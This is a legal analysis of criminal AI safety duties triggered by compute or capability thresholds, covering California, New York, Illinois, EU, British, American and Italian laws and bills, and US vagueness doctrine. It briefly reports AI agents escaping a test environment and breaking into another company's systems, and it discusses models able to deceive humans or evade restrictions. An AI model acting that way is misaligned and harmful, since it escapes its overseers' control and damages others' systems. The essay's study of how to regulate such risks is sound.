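# Legal certainty when criminal AI safety duties are triggered by capability evaluations

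## How a test result or a compute figure can create a criminal duty

A criminal safety duty is a legal duty to take safety measures or refrain from an activity, and breaching it is a crime. Some lawmakers and legal scholars want to place such duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Hardly anyone wants the duties to apply to every chatbot, so a proposal needs a trigger, meaning a fact that brings a particular model or developer under the duty. The trigger can be the amount of computing used to build the model or the result of a test of what the model can do. Criminal law ordinarily requires that people be able to find out in advance what it forbids. A test result may not give them that notice, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different results.

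In a hypothetical case, a statute divides AI models into a lower and a higher tier. A model belongs in the higher tier if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and anyone who releases a higher-tier model without certain safeguards commits a crime. A developer tests a new model on a simulated network, and it fails in all twenty tries. The developer places the model in the lower tier and releases it with the lighter safeguards that tier requires. Five months later, a regulator tests the same model with better tools and more time, and it succeeds in six of twenty tries. The regulator now says that the model belonged in the higher tier from the day of its release, although nobody at the company lied and nobody has been harmed so far.

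### Tests, thresholds and tiers

The developer ran a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, in this case in a dangerous field. A tier is a class of models with its own set of duties, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model enters a higher tier. The gap between the two results in the case comes from elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated tries. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that succeeds three times in ten would fail twenty times in a row less than once in a thousand. If the regulator is right, the developer under-classified its model, meaning it placed the model in a lower tier than the model's true capabilities call for. Over-classification is the opposite error, and it leads the developer to pay for safeguards or hold back a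 product with little or no gain in safety.

Training compute is a simpler quantity, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). The threshold in the American state laws is 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion.

Laws scale duties to capability partly because of the danger and partly to limit the burden of compliance. California's legislature gave both reasons in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models (the industry's name for the most capable ones). According to the Act's findings, as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the aim was to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislators conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic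 risks too, and left that for later legislation.

Danger is very hard to measure, so lawmakers use proxies. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two main ones, compute and capabilities. Compute is easy to measure and verify, and a developer can estimate it before a training run begins. Capabilities are much harder to measure accurately, and developers generally cannot measure them until the model exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. As engineers find more efficient methods, they can build very capable models that stay below a fixed compute threshold.

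The choice of trigger determines when the developer in the invented case could learn its tier. Under a compute threshold, it could have worked this out while planning the training run. Under a capability threshold, it had to build the model at full cost before it could find out. SB 53 seems to reflect this concern. It tells California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the Act's definitions, considering whether people can tell before training or release that a definition covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

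### What changes when the duty is criminal

A company that breaks a civil rule usually pays money. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), the liability researcher Darryl Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong, whereas a conviction condemns it publicly. After a conviction, a court can also order the company to withdraw a model, or place the company on probation under a supervised compliance programme. Officers can be imprisoned, although the company itself cannot. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia under which an officer faces up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work.

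A government that sues for a civil penalty normally has to show that its version of events is more likely than not. Because the consequences of a criminal conviction are so heavy, a prosecutor has to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. If the model's tier is one of those elements, the prosecutor would have to use the regulator's six successes to prove it to a jury to that standard, and the developer's lawyers would challenge the use of the better tools.

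That protection helps a defendant at trial, but it does little for an engineer who has to decide in March whether the company may release a model in April. This is one reason criminal law also requires clarity in advance. Under the legality principle, courts may punish people only under a law that was clear and in force when they acted. In the United States, the vagueness doctrine also voids a law that gives no fair notice or invites arbitrary enforcement. A vague criminal law leaves police and prosecutors to decide whom to pursue, which is a troubling amount of power when only a handful of companies could be defendants.

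Unclear legal limits also cause problems in ordinary regulation. *Legal Considerations* describes companies that overcomply out of caution and others that undercomply by accident and are punished for it. The threat of prison makes both problems worse. A firm can set money aside for a possible fine, but an individual officer cannot do the same for a prison sentence, and so will tend to avoid anything near the legal limit, including work that the legislature never meant to forbid. For much the same reason, American courts accept looser wording in civil statutes than in criminal ones, because less is at stake if the wording misleads someone.

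### The penalties enacted by December 2026

None of the four best-known laws on frontier AI would make the developer in the invented case a criminal. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier statutes passed by California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Their penalty clauses are civil, and as of December 2026 only California's is in force; those of New York and Illinois start to apply in 2027. The penalty clauses in New York's RAISE Act (as published by the New York State Senate) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow California's closely, with higher caps for repeat violations. In the European Union, the European Commission itself imposes administrative fines on providers of general-purpose models under Article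 101 of the AI Act (as published on the Commission's service desk).

| Law | Line for the heaviest duties | Maximum penalty | Kind of penalty and who seeks it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations and developer revenue above $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | Civil; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure filing | Civil; Attorney General, with the daily penalty in the hands of a state financial regulator | 1 January 2027 |
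| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | Civil; Attorney General, with the daily penalty in the hands of the state emergency agency | Filings from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | "High impact capabilities", with a presumption above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Administrative; European Commission | Fines since 2 August 2026 |

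New York's lawmakers cut the state's figures from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million in an amendment that also added the revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the first version, which contained no prison terms, in December 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

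The state laws do contain capability thresholds, but indirectly. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, which may be tiered. The developer sets these thresholds itself, and it owes a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", a phrase all three statutes share. If the developer in the invented case promised in its framework to run twenty tries on a simulated network, ran them, and acted on the result, it arguably complied even though the result was misleading, because its duty was to follow its own procedure. Under a statute that attaches the duty to the model's real ability, following that procedure would not be enough.

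The European rule is closer to the invented statute. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Using more than 10^25 operations to train a model creates only a presumption that it has these capabilities, and the Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision. But the Commission may fine a provider only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer whose honest test went wrong would have an argument to make at each of these stages.

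Triggers that carry criminal penalties exist mainly in bills and drafts, and the other rules may also change. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove three of the four rows from the table.

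### A crime of failing to prevent harm

A criminal law for AI companies can also work without a capability trigger. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, a company is guilty if a specified wrong or harm occurs and it cannot show that it had reasonable preventive procedures. British law already has such offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. For the fraud offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable. Slabe proposed an AI version in August 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Prosecutors would have to prove that the conduct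 of an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system, whether publicly or only in-house. The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed.

On these terms, the developer in the invented case has committed no crime yet, because no harm has occurred. Suppose the released model then breaks into a hospital's network and does enough damage to cross the statutory threshold. Slabe's offence has no capability tiers, but the model's capability would still affect whether the developer's precautions were "reasonable". Precautions that are ample for a model that cannot break into a defended network may be reckless for one that can. The prosecutor would point to the regulator's six successes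 and to the safeguards other companies apply to models of that strength, while the developer would point to its own twenty failures. The court would then have to decide whether twenty tries with those tools amounted to a careful test.

In such a trial, getting the tier wrong is one piece of evidence about care, and a developer who does so can still be acquitted. In the invented statute, the tier is part of the crime itself, so careful testing helps only if the legislature has also included a defence or a fault element, meaning a state of mind or carelessness that the prosecution must prove. A legislature could also combine the two designs by adding to Slabe's offence a rule that precautions below those of the proper tier are never reasonable. The capability line would then largely determine guilt again, at least once harm had occurred.

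Slabe writes that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". This is plausible if courts judge a lab's testing by what good testers were doing when the model was released. It is less plausible if a jury that has just heard about the harm judges the testing by what is now known about the model's capabilities.

### An unclear line and a wrong measurement

The developer's problem in the invented case has two sources, and better drafting can fix only one of them. The first is uncertainty of meaning. The statute refers to a model that "can break into a well-defended company network", but it is unclear how often the model must succeed (once in twenty tries or once in a thousand), which tools it may have, and how good the defences must be. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, had the same weakness. One of its definitions covered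 models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can apply this standard with the certainty of a compute count.

Suppose the legislature fixes the wording so that a model belongs in the higher tier if its true success rate is at least 25% on a named test network with a listed set of tools. The developer runs the test twenty times, and five or more successes would put the model at or above the threshold. Yet a model with a true rate of 30%, clearly in the higher tier, will succeed four or fewer times in almost a quarter of such sets of twenty by chance alone. The developer knows exactly what the law forbids but still cannot be sure which tier the model belongs in. This is uncertainty of fact, which more testing reduces but does not remove.

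The legislature decides who bears the risk of that remaining error. If the crime depends on the model's true ability, the developer bears it and may be convicted because of an unlucky or unskilled measurement. Under a rule based on the score from a prescribed test, the developer whose model scores four is not liable, and the public is exposed to a more dangerous model with lighter safeguards. That rule also gives developers a reason to test badly. The legislature can split the risk by punishing only developers who tested carelessly or ignored a result they disliked, but judges and juries must then decide what counts as careful testing in a field where the methods change every few months.

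## Criminal AI bills and the triggers they use

Three texts written in 2026 would make some AI safety failures punishable by prison, and each uses a different trigger. The trigger in a British bill is a meaningful improvement in a model's ability at a dangerous skill. An American bill combines a compute threshold with a list of forbidden traits. The trigger in an Italian draft decree depends mostly on the task people give an AI system.

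The British and American bills target superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms people so broadly that they could lose control of it. Supporters want the law to apply before anyone builds such a system, so both bills also restrict abilities that might lead to superintelligence. Those restrictions would probably affect companies long before the ban on superintelligence did.

### The British bill and "material" improvement

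The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September 2026. A full draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was online by May. The version introduced in Parliament may have different wording or clause numbers from this draft.

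Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to subvert, get round or neutralise the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition contains no number or test, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a particular system meets it unless it had already caused a disaster. The clauses on earlier warning signs are therefore likely to matter more in practice.

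Clause 5 of the draft defines one group of these signs, "precursor skills", as abilities whose growth is a reasonable sign that superintelligence is getting closer, and which the Home Secretary has listed in regulations (rules that a minister makes under powers in an Act). Four skills must be on the list: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological or nuclear weapons. The system must be able to do these things independently, with people playing no more than a nominal part or simply carrying out its instructions. Even so, the list is wide. The financial skill covers control of assets or revenue "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", so an AI agent that runs a small online shop and pays for its own web hosting arguably has it.

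The main offence covers work that produces a "material improvement" in such a skill; merely having the skill does not make a system illegal. The offence therefore depends on the change in ability, whereas a capability threshold depends on the level reached. A weak model that goes from no successes in twenty tries to three may have improved materially, while a much stronger model has not improved if its score stays the same after retraining.

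Under clause 13, an improvement is material if a person with expertise in evaluating AI capabilities would, on the evidence reasonably available at the time, consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The clause does not specify the starting point for this comparison. If it is the same system before training, every competent new model has improved materially, because a model has no skills until its developer trains it. If it is the company's previous model, a company could make a large improvement over several models without any single step being material.

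The Home Secretary may also prescribe test methods and thresholds, but the results would be "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of a material improvement. Suppose the regulations name a test and set the threshold at five successes in twenty tries. If a developer's model scores four, the prosecution can still call an expert to testify that the improvement was material. If the model scores six, the developer can call its own expert to testify, for example, that the test problems had leaked into the training data and inflated the score. This makes the rule harder to game, but it also means developers can't rely on the threshold when deciding what to train.

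### From an improvement to a conviction

A material improvement can lead to a conviction in two ways. Clause 7 makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development, and it counts any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating. A security firm that trains a model to break into networks, so that it can find its clients' weak points before criminals do, would probably commit the bill's main offence even though its model is nowhere near superintelligence. Clause 7 also prevents the firm from defending itself by showing that it meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline of other research.

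Developers who never aimed at a precursor skill can also commit the offence if they act with "reckless disregard" of the risk. Clause 8 requires a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. They must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. English criminal courts normally call defendants "reckless" only if they saw the risk, but the draft would also catch people who should have thought about it and did not.

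Clause 8 helps the prosecution by having the court presume that the substantial risk existed if the defendant's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose a company trains a general model to write better software, and the model also gets better at hacking. Once the prosecution has shown that improvement, the main question at trial is whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead. The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company ignored warnings or test results. It must also give the company credit for any extra precautions, except those meant to manage a superintelligence after it exists, so a well-designed containment facility would count for little.

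Clause 13 also contains a more ordinary criminal safety duty. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid material improvements in precursor skills. These precautions must include filtering the training data and making sure that training does not reward the skills. Developers would also have to watch for other abilities that could carry over into the listed ones, and programming is an obvious candidate. The duty applies to AI developers in general, with no minimum compute or revenue, but the burden on each must be proportionate to the risk. Breaking these rules without a reasonable excuse is a crime. It can also be enough to establish reckless disregard under clause 8, if the breach has a material connection with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary.

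A developer can find out that clause 13 applies to it without a test result, but this isn't true of the main offence, which carries the heaviest penalty. The draft has a serious gap here. Its expert test for materiality applies only "for the purposes of this section", meaning clause 13. Clauses 7 and 8 also use the phrase "material improvement" and refer to clause 5, but clause 5 defines only the skills, not the word "material". A court would probably borrow the test from clause 13, but until one did, engineers would have less guidance about the main offence than about any other.

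This gap would greatly affect the developer in the invented case. If the clause 13 test applies, the developer can argue that an expert who saw only the twenty failures would have found no meaningful increase. The prosecutor would answer that the regulator's better tools already existed, so better evidence was "reasonably available". If the test does not apply, the developer may be unable to make this argument about timing.

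The maximum sentence for an individual under clause 17 is life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and further daily fines if the offence continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and related equipment, and normally their destruction. Clause 14 bans intentional work on automating AI research, with the same penalties.

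Breaching the clause 13 precautions is punishable only by a fine, at a level the Home Secretary would set, and as drafted even the fine might fail. The penalty in clause 20 applies to "an offence under section 13(7)", but the offence is in 13(9). Subsection 13(7) contains only the minister's duty to review the reasoning behind the precautions. Two subsections of clause 6 also cite themselves by mistake, and clause 18 refers to a subsection of clause 14 that does not exist. These errors look like leftovers from renumbering, and a parliamentary lawyer could fix them quickly. But courts hesitate to guess at corrections to penal laws, and a defendant's lawyer would certainly notice that the offence has no working penalty clause.

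The bill is unlikely to be tested in court because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not part of the government. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) makes the same point about bills without government backing and adds that their sponsors often want to raise awareness. That fits Sobel's case for the bill in PoliticsHome, which argued that ministers must treat superintelligence as a national security priority and put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined the coalition behind ControlAI's call for binding rules.

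### The American bill: a compute limit and six traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) in early September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Its simplest trigger is a compute threshold. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

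The EU AI Act uses the same figure, but a developer that crosses it can keep working while it disputes the presumption about its model. Under the American bill, the developer would have to stop, and it could not easily predict when the pause would end, because many government departments would struggle to show that they were fully staffed.

The ban on superintelligence itself is much harder to apply. In Stan's account, it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and also one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. Including modified systems would have made elicitation part of the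 definition of the crime. A model that failed every test could still count as a superintelligence if a modest amount of extra training would make it pass, so a developer would have had to guess how capable someone else could make its model.

Long before a system reaches either definition, it may have one of the bill's "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The magazine names two of them, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more:

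- the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it
- the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of these traits, including for internal use, so the ban could apply to an investor or a corporate customer as well as to the company that built the model. As the two publications describe them, the traits have no stated threshold. Read literally, "deceive humans" covers a poker program that bluffs. A prosecutor would probably not bring that case, but the limits of the crime would then depend on prosecutors' judgment rather than on the text.

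The bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as Reason points out. American courts usually take recklessness to mean that the defendant knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. On that reading, the developer in the invented case would have a good defence if it sincerely trusted the result of its twenty failed tries, but an engineer's email warning that the test was too weak would undermine that defence. The British draft is stricter, because a developer could be guilty without having thought about the risk.

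The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that it would apply "in some cases". In their early summary, Sanders and Casar compared this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also wanted companies to face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

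### Does the American bill cover today's models?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are already developing. The best evidence for this is the press release announcing the bill, in which its sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People can argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" is less open to argument.

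This reading of the bill seems right, but whether it is an objection depends on what one wants the bill to do. Sanders has said that a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, and a law that covers today's strongest models would certainly do that. However, the bill also provides for the period after the pause, when the new department would charter companies to build advanced AI. If the leading models already have two of the forbidden traits, it is hard to see which of their developers the department could charter.

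The sponsors' early summary contains a possible answer. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, so a company might train the capability out of its model and then apply for a charter. Someone would then have to check that the capability was gone. The invented case raises the same problem, but here the developer needs the test not to find the capability to stay out of prison.

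Schlangen objects more broadly that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Sanders and Casar would presumably accept that description, since they think it is a mistake to wait for harm. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. He argued that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI "is less regulated than the average food truck". He has also said that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. ABC News quotes supporters of the bill at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

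These are serious arguments about how much is at stake, but they support a compute limit at least as well as a list of traits. A legislator who accepted all of them could still prefer a compute limit because engineers can calculate compute in advance.

Opponents have mostly attacked the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called it "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Casar has replied to such criticism that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical uses. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Others accept the case for a pause but object to one country pausing alone. The bill would direct the new department to pursue international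 agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

The bill has not become law, and ABC News judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when it appeared. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar is already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When an interviewer asked him how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, the existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need to define the term, and the whole offense might depend on that definition.

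### Italy: high-risk uses and missing safety measures

In Law 132 of September 2025, the Italian parliament instructed the government to write new offences for people who fail to adopt safety measures for AI. The resulting draft decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), has little to do with superintelligence. The government sent it to the Senate for an opinion on 24 June 2026. Law 132 set an October 2026 deadline for adopting the final text, which may differ from the June draft.

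The draft would add an Article 437-bis to the penal code, right after an existing crime of failing to install equipment that prevents accidents at work. The new offence would apply to anyone who designs, trains, produces, sells or professionally uses a "high-risk" AI system and fails to provide technical measures or human oversight suitable for preventing alterations in how the system works, if a concrete danger results. The sentence would be one to five years if the danger is to an individual's life or safety, and two to eight years if it is to public safety or state security. Outsiders who tamper with a system would face longer sentences, up to ten years in the worst cases.

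Unlike the British and American bills, this offence requires concrete danger. Under those bills, a developer can commit a crime in a sealed laboratory even if there is no danger to anyone that a prosecutor could identify. Italian prosecutors would have to prove that the missing safeguard put people at real risk in the case at hand. They could prosecute before anyone was injured, whereas Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence would require an injury.

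The draft uses the EU AI Act's definition of "high-risk", which depends mainly on a system's use rather than its capability. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use is on a list that includes screening job applicants and helping to run a water supply. The developer in the invented case would therefore probably commit no crime under Article 437-bis, whatever the regulator's tests showed, unless its model became part of a system with a listed use. Even then, the missing measures would have to concern alterations in how the system works, and a model that breaks into a network exactly as its user instructed has not obviously been altered.

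A trigger based on use makes it easier for a company to know whether the duties apply. A company selling a recruitment tool knows what the tool is for and who is buying it, and new prompting techniques will not change that. Classification still requires some judgement, however. A provider whose system falls within a listed use may conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and may then treat it as not high-risk. The provider has to document this assessment, and an authority may later disagree. A provider can therefore under-classify its system in good faith under this trigger too, though the dispute would be about the system's role in a decision rather than how well anyone had tested it.

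The drafting is also a little loose. The government explains that Article 11 of the decree imports the definitions in Article 3 of the AI Act, including the one for high-risk systems. Article 3 has no such definition, because the rules for classifying systems are in Article 6. Any court could work out what the drafters meant. It is harder to determine which measures are "suitable". That word separates a lawful safeguard from a criminal omission, and companies may find several competing technical standards for it.

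The government recognises this problem and responds by narrowing the fault element. The basic offence requires intent, and a second form covers only gross negligence, with the sentence reduced by between a sixth and a third. The government borrowed the idea from a 2017 law on medical liability. It says it wants to punish glaring breaches of care without criminalising every departure from a technical standard, in a field that changes quickly and where national, European and international standards coexist. This protects a provider that made a defensible judgement about its system, but a grossly negligent engineer still faces up to six years and eight months in prison if the danger was to the public.

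Companies would pay between 600 and 1,000 "quotas", units whose value an Italian court sets partly according to a company's finances. At the usual rates, that is roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million. A court could also suspend a company's authorisations, ban it from advertising, or exclude it from public contracts and subsidies. The government chose not to let courts ban a company from doing business altogether because it considered such a ban disproportionate, whereas the American sponsors proposed a corporate death penalty.

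### The three triggers

| Measure | Trigger | Fault element | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (ControlAI's draft) | Main offence: work towards superintelligence, including a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Precautions: developing an AI system | Main offence: intention or "reckless disregard". Precautions: breach without reasonable excuse | Main offence: life in prison, or for companies £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. Precautions: a fine | Private member's bill, introduced September 2026 |
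| US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | 10^25 operations for the pause and later charter; any one of six precursor traits; superintelligence itself | Recklessness is enough | 20 years in prison | Text released 23 September 2026; not law |
| Italian draft decree, Article 437-bis | High-risk status under the EU AI Act, mainly a matter of use, plus a concrete danger | Intent or gross negligence | 8 years in prison, or 10 for outsiders who tamper with a system | Draft sent to the Senate 24 June 2026 |

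## What fair notice requires of a criminal law

A developer on trial under the British, American or Italian text would probably argue first that nobody could have known what the law forbade. Courts have heard this argument for more than a century, including in cases about loitering and the sale of vitamins in supermarkets, and they often reject it. It is strongest when the wording leaves open what the crime consists of, and much weaker when the wording is clear but the defendant found it hard to establish the facts. A capability threshold can cause either problem, so the argument's chances depend largely on which one the judges think is present.

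### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The leading American test comes from *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), a U.S. Supreme Court case about labourers' wages. Oklahoma required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate crime, punishable by up to six months in prison. A company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner told it the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute, although his own survey of local employers had found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court held that a criminal law violates due process if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application". Nobody could tell whether the "current rate" meant the lowest local wage, the highest or the average, or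 how far the "locality" extended.

In Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), the Court gave two main reasons for the rule. A vague law can punish people who had no warning, and police officers, judges and juries have to make policy case by case. The Court still upheld the ordinance at issue, which banned noise that disturbed lessons at a nearby school, because people can judge whether a noise disrupts a lesson. In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), it struck down a California law that required people who loitered to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what was credible. The police had stopped one man, Edward Lawson, about fifteen times in two years under the law. The Court described guidelines for law enforcement as more important than notice.

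The Court repeated in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that a law is void if it fails on either ground. For AI companies, arbitrary enforcement may be the bigger worry, because a trait as vague as "deceive humans" in the American bill would let a prosecutor charge one company and spare a rival with a similar model.

The government could not save such a provision just by pointing to a model that obviously deceives people. In Johnson, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be both. But the Court has also long held that, outside free-speech cases, people whose own conduct is clearly illegal cannot complain that the law is unclear for others. The two positions are hard to reconcile, so a developer whose model has already broken into a real company's network would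 be a poor choice to bring the challenge.

### Why companies get less protection

In Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), an Illinois village required shops to have a licence to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers argued that the requirement was too vague, and lost. The Court explained that it applies a looser test to economic regulation because businesses have to plan carefully anyway, can read the rules before acting, and can often ask the regulator what a rule means. The Court also accepts that a fault element can make up for some vagueness, because people who know they are doing what the law forbids need less warning.

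Frontier AI developers seem well suited to this looser test because there are few of them, they employ many lawyers, and several already work with government evaluators. The wording also doesn't have to make sense to the general public. In Connally, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had upheld laws written in technical terms if the people subject to them knew the terms well enough to apply them. But a technical term doesn't give fair notice if it has no agreed technical meaning, and engineers agree much less about when a model "uplifts" the design of a biological weapon than about what a floating-point operation is.

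A fault element has a similar limit. Suppose a law punishes only those who *knowingly* release a model with "dangerous capabilities". This requirement protects a developer that honestly believed its model lacked a particular capability. But it does not define which capabilities count as dangerous, and without a definition a developer can't know whether it is breaking the law.

Two considerations could still lead a court towards the stricter test. Prison is a much heavier penalty than the fines in Hoffman Estates. The Court also demands more precision when a law interferes with free speech, and Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) quotes it on this point to explain why a Texas law on app stores was blocked. A developer might argue that publishing a model is speech, since one federal appeals court accepted in 2000 that computer source code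 can be protected expression. That argument fits a trained model less well, because a model consists of billions of numbers that no person can read. A ban on training a model in private would be even harder to present as a restriction on speech.

### Doubt about the law and doubt about the facts

The distinction that matters most for capability thresholds comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Williams* (2008). The case concerned a federal law against knowingly offering or requesting child pornography. The law applied when the way someone made the offer or request reflected a belief that the material was child pornography, or was intended to make others believe it was. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the material existed. An appeals court found the wording about belief and intent too vague. It imagined an email with a photograph of toddlers asleep in pyjamas, sent by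 a proud grandparent, by someone who forwards cute pictures to everybody, or by an abuser hoping to trade for something worse. The judges reasoned that the emails would look the same, so a prosecutor could arguably charge all three senders.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that no reasonable jury could convict on that email without further facts, and that the appeals court's more basic mistake was to think that a law is vague because close cases can be imagined. Virtually any law has close cases, and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt protects defendants in them. A law is vague when it is unclear what fact makes a person guilty, not when a clearly defined fact is hard to prove.

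Scalia contrasted the pornography law with earlier laws against "annoying" or "indecent" conduct. The Court had struck those down because they relied on subjective judgements that no definition or settled legal meaning narrowed. Whether someone held a belief, by contrast, is a true-or-false question, even though no one can observe the belief directly. Juries infer the answer to such questions every day from what people said and did.

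Much of the debate about capability triggers depends on this distinction, because the Constitution protects defendants against uncertainty about what a law means but not against uncertainty about the facts. Under the loosely worded version of the invented statute, the developer can argue that the legislature never specified the incriminating fact. Under the version with a 25% threshold, a developer that saw four successes in twenty tries and wrongly guessed that the true rate was below the threshold has no vagueness argument, even if it was just unlucky.

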